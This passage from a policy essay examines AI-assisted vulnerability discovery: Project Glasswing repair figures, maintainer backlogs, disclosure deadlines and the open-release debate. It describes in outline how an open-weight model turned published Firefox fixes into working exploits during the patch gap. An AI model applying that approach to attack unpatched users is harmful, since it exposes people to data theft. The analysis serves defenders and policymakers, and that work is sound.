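| Patched by maintainers | 629 | Patches released, though users may not have installed them |
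| Marked "fixed" in the public ledger | 217 | A narrower count of open-source fixes |
| Verified by partners | At least 129,000 | April to July, from a survey of some partners |

All the rows except the last two come from Anthropic's own dashboard of 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12 per cent, which is low. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of only 0.6 per cent, but that total includes flaws that maintainers had not been told about and so could not fix.

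The 217 also comes from Anthropic, whose public ledger of individual findings had 7,349 entries in November, of which 217 were labelled "fixed". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, treats the 217 as part of the 629. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", so it is unclear why the two numbers differ. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish such an entry together with a fix.

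VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 in September to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump reflects Anthropic's record-keeping more than rediscovery by other people. VulnCheck had taken it as a sign that others were finding the same flaws first while the reports waited. Some rediscoveries may be among the 419 entries that Anthropic withdrew, since the "withdrawn" label can cover flaws that were already known.

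The dashboard and the ledger leave out what the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total of 217, so the ledger cannot show the result of the whole project. By Anthropic's figures, partners found about 96 per cent of all the verified vulnerabilities, and outsiders can track what happened to only the other 4 per cent.

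This makes the 129,000 very hard to check. A "verified" flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily repaired. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, but those partners may be the ones that had found the most. Schneier (2026) had already complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing was patched and that the company was asking people to trust it.

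The ledger partly addresses that complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Changing even one letter of the description would change the hash, so when Anthropic later reveals the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. There is no such record for the partners' findings.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, and doubts that the rest were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. The number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers got to them. Attackers never use most published vulnerabilities anyway, so a low number fits both explanations. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in its own interpretation.

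### Why repairs fell behind

Finding flaws has become much easier. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). People still have to check the results, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

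The reports also vary in quality. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated serious. They confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws but only 62 per cent as serious ones. On request, OSS Scanner sends projects findings that no person has reviewed. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program in which Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw, published 34 such reports. They rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet judged the other 9. Curl may be an unusually hard target because others had already searched it thoroughly, but someone still had to read every report. According to KIberblick, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly since 26 October because its maintainers could not keep up.

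If maintainers released the 629 patches over the seven months of Glasswing, they averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 reports would take about four years to clear, while open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months. Four years is probably an overestimate, because some reports are wrong and AI may help maintainers work faster. But it covers only the findings Anthropic has already sent, and about 31,600 candidates still await review.

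Companies can patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to ownership, because a company can change its own program without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

Even a prompt patch can take a long time to reach everyone. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each manufacturer has to include the new version in its products, and each owner then has to update the device. AI can help write patches, but The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that such patches can introduce new flaws.

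### When a fix gives the flaw away

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Mozilla publishes the code of its fixes before it sends the update to Firefox users, and the short period in between is known as the patch gap. Epoch AI's October study of GLM 5.3 measured how dangerous this gap had become. The open-weight model turned such fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each.

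*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that a Firefox user only had to load a web page for the attack to work. An attacker could then have read files on the computer and stolen saved passwords. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model succeeded against every version of Firefox that was current between 17 September and 26 October, and that Firefox 159 closed the hole. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, according to a Russian summary, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Attackers therefore could not count on equally cheap results everywhere, though a better model might still succeed against Chrome.

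Mozilla made better use of early access than almost any other organisation whose results are public, but its users were still exposed. Finding more flaws with a better model leads to more fixes, and each fix made public before users get the update gives attackers a clue. Mozilla could reduce this risk by sending updates sooner or publishing the code later, but not by finding more flaws.

In late October 2026, a wave of critical disclosures became known as "Black October". It included a flaw called PHP2Shell and a disclosure affecting the code-sharing platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain. The following week, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected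 theft of billions of dollars. Lambert cautions that the theft is weak evidence about AI because such companies have a long history of being hacked.

Defenders who search harder will disclose more flaws, so a wave of disclosures in October could be a sign that they are using the buffer rather than a sign of more attacks. But each disclosure also starts a race between attackers and the people installing the patch. When hundreds of thousands of organisations receive several urgent patches in the same week, some will install them late.

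### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the software's maker and set a date on which they will publish the details, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline puts pressure on makers that would otherwise do nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that began searching for flaws in widely used software in 2014, helped make 90 days the usual deadline. In 2025 it kept that deadline but began announcing each report within a week, without technical details, so that companies using the affected software could prepare.

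Anthropic goes further in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From 1 January 2027, it will cut the disclosure period for flaws it reports to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for all others. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full details. It will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems in power stations, and will keep a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

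The reason it gives is rediscovery. If one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing this more often but gives no rate. The deadline matters little if rediscovery is slow. At 12.7 per cent a year, the revised rate that Herr and colleagues found for software flaws in 2017, someone else would find a given flaw within 90 days about 3 per cent of the time, and within 30 days about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent a month, the illustrative rate used earlier for AI, those chances rise to 49 and 20 per cent, so someone else would often find the flaw before a 90-day deadline expired.

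But publishing sooner helps only if it makes maintainers patch sooner. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, well within 30 days. That average presumably covered only flaws that already had a patch, which would tend to be the ones that were quick to fix. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November had no patch. If maintainers keep working at the same speed, a shorter deadline will give attackers the details of more unpatched flaws. Anthropic tries to limit this by sending a suggested patch where possible and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a project many reports.

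### How long to hold the best models back

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a nonproliferation strategy earlier in 2025. They wanted to keep models that could cause catastrophic harm away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards against harmful requests. Supporters argue that some terrorist group will eventually try to use such a model, and that a single success could kill thousands of people.

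The repair figures from 2026 strengthen the case for restriction. If maintainers need years to deal with the reports they already have, a buffer of a few months is far too short, and each extra month helps.

Toner agrees about the danger but thinks that indefinite restriction would fail and would threaten freedom. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a given level of hacking skill takes less computing power each year. Toner does support delaying open releases by months or years, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation want no more than that when pressed. She and they disagree mostly about how long the delay should be.

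The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise another objection to restriction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies' security and decisions. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a mild example, in which defenders everywhere lost a tool overnight through no fault of their own. A supporter of restriction can answer that the shutdown ended after 19 days, whereas releasing a dangerous model's weights is permanent. A few data centres are also easier to guard than thousands of copies.

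Anthropic's compromise is to delay general release and give selected defenders access first. This uses the buffer efficiently, since a repair in widely used software also protects people who have never heard of the model. Critics can object that a private company should not decide who counts as a defender, and that a small hospital is unlikely to be chosen. The hospital still benefits when its suppliers repair their products, but attackers also get in through weak passwords and badly configured networks, which suppliers' patches will not fix. For those problems the hospital needs its own staff, advice and perhaps access to a good model.

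Open release would give the hospital that access without an application. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation and see open models as a way to avoid dependence on a few companies. They also point out that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the harm depends on what the user does afterwards. Anthropic's own test gives some support to this, since the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 tasks regardless of who was asking. The hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers without permission, and could keep using it if a foreign government or developer objected. Software companies have a further advantage over attackers because they can search their code for flaws before releasing it.

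But attackers receive the model on the same day. They can use an exploit as soon as it works, while defenders have to wait for a maintainer to write a patch and for users to install it. The Firefox result shows how cheaply a determined attacker can exploit this delay. Open release is therefore safer for software that updates itself within days than for hospital equipment that may run unchanged for years.

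Black October led Lambert, a longtime supporter of open models, to ask in his title whether he had been wrong. He thinks the strain on responders "seems like the system working", because more people and money are going into patching. He compares the growth in vulnerabilities to an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply before it levels off, and expects the levelling off to take a long time. Someone who shares his optimism about the long run could still want to delay the next open release while the number of unpatched flaws is rising.

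The experience of 2026 supports a limited delay, with early access for defenders, where they can use the time. Mozilla and Cloudflare could repair their own code, and both found far more flaws than before. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December make an even stronger case for holding something back, since replacements already exist and owners mainly need time to switch. The argument is much weaker for a volunteer project with 50 unread reports. Six more months of restriction would do little for its users unless someone also paid a programmer to read the reports.
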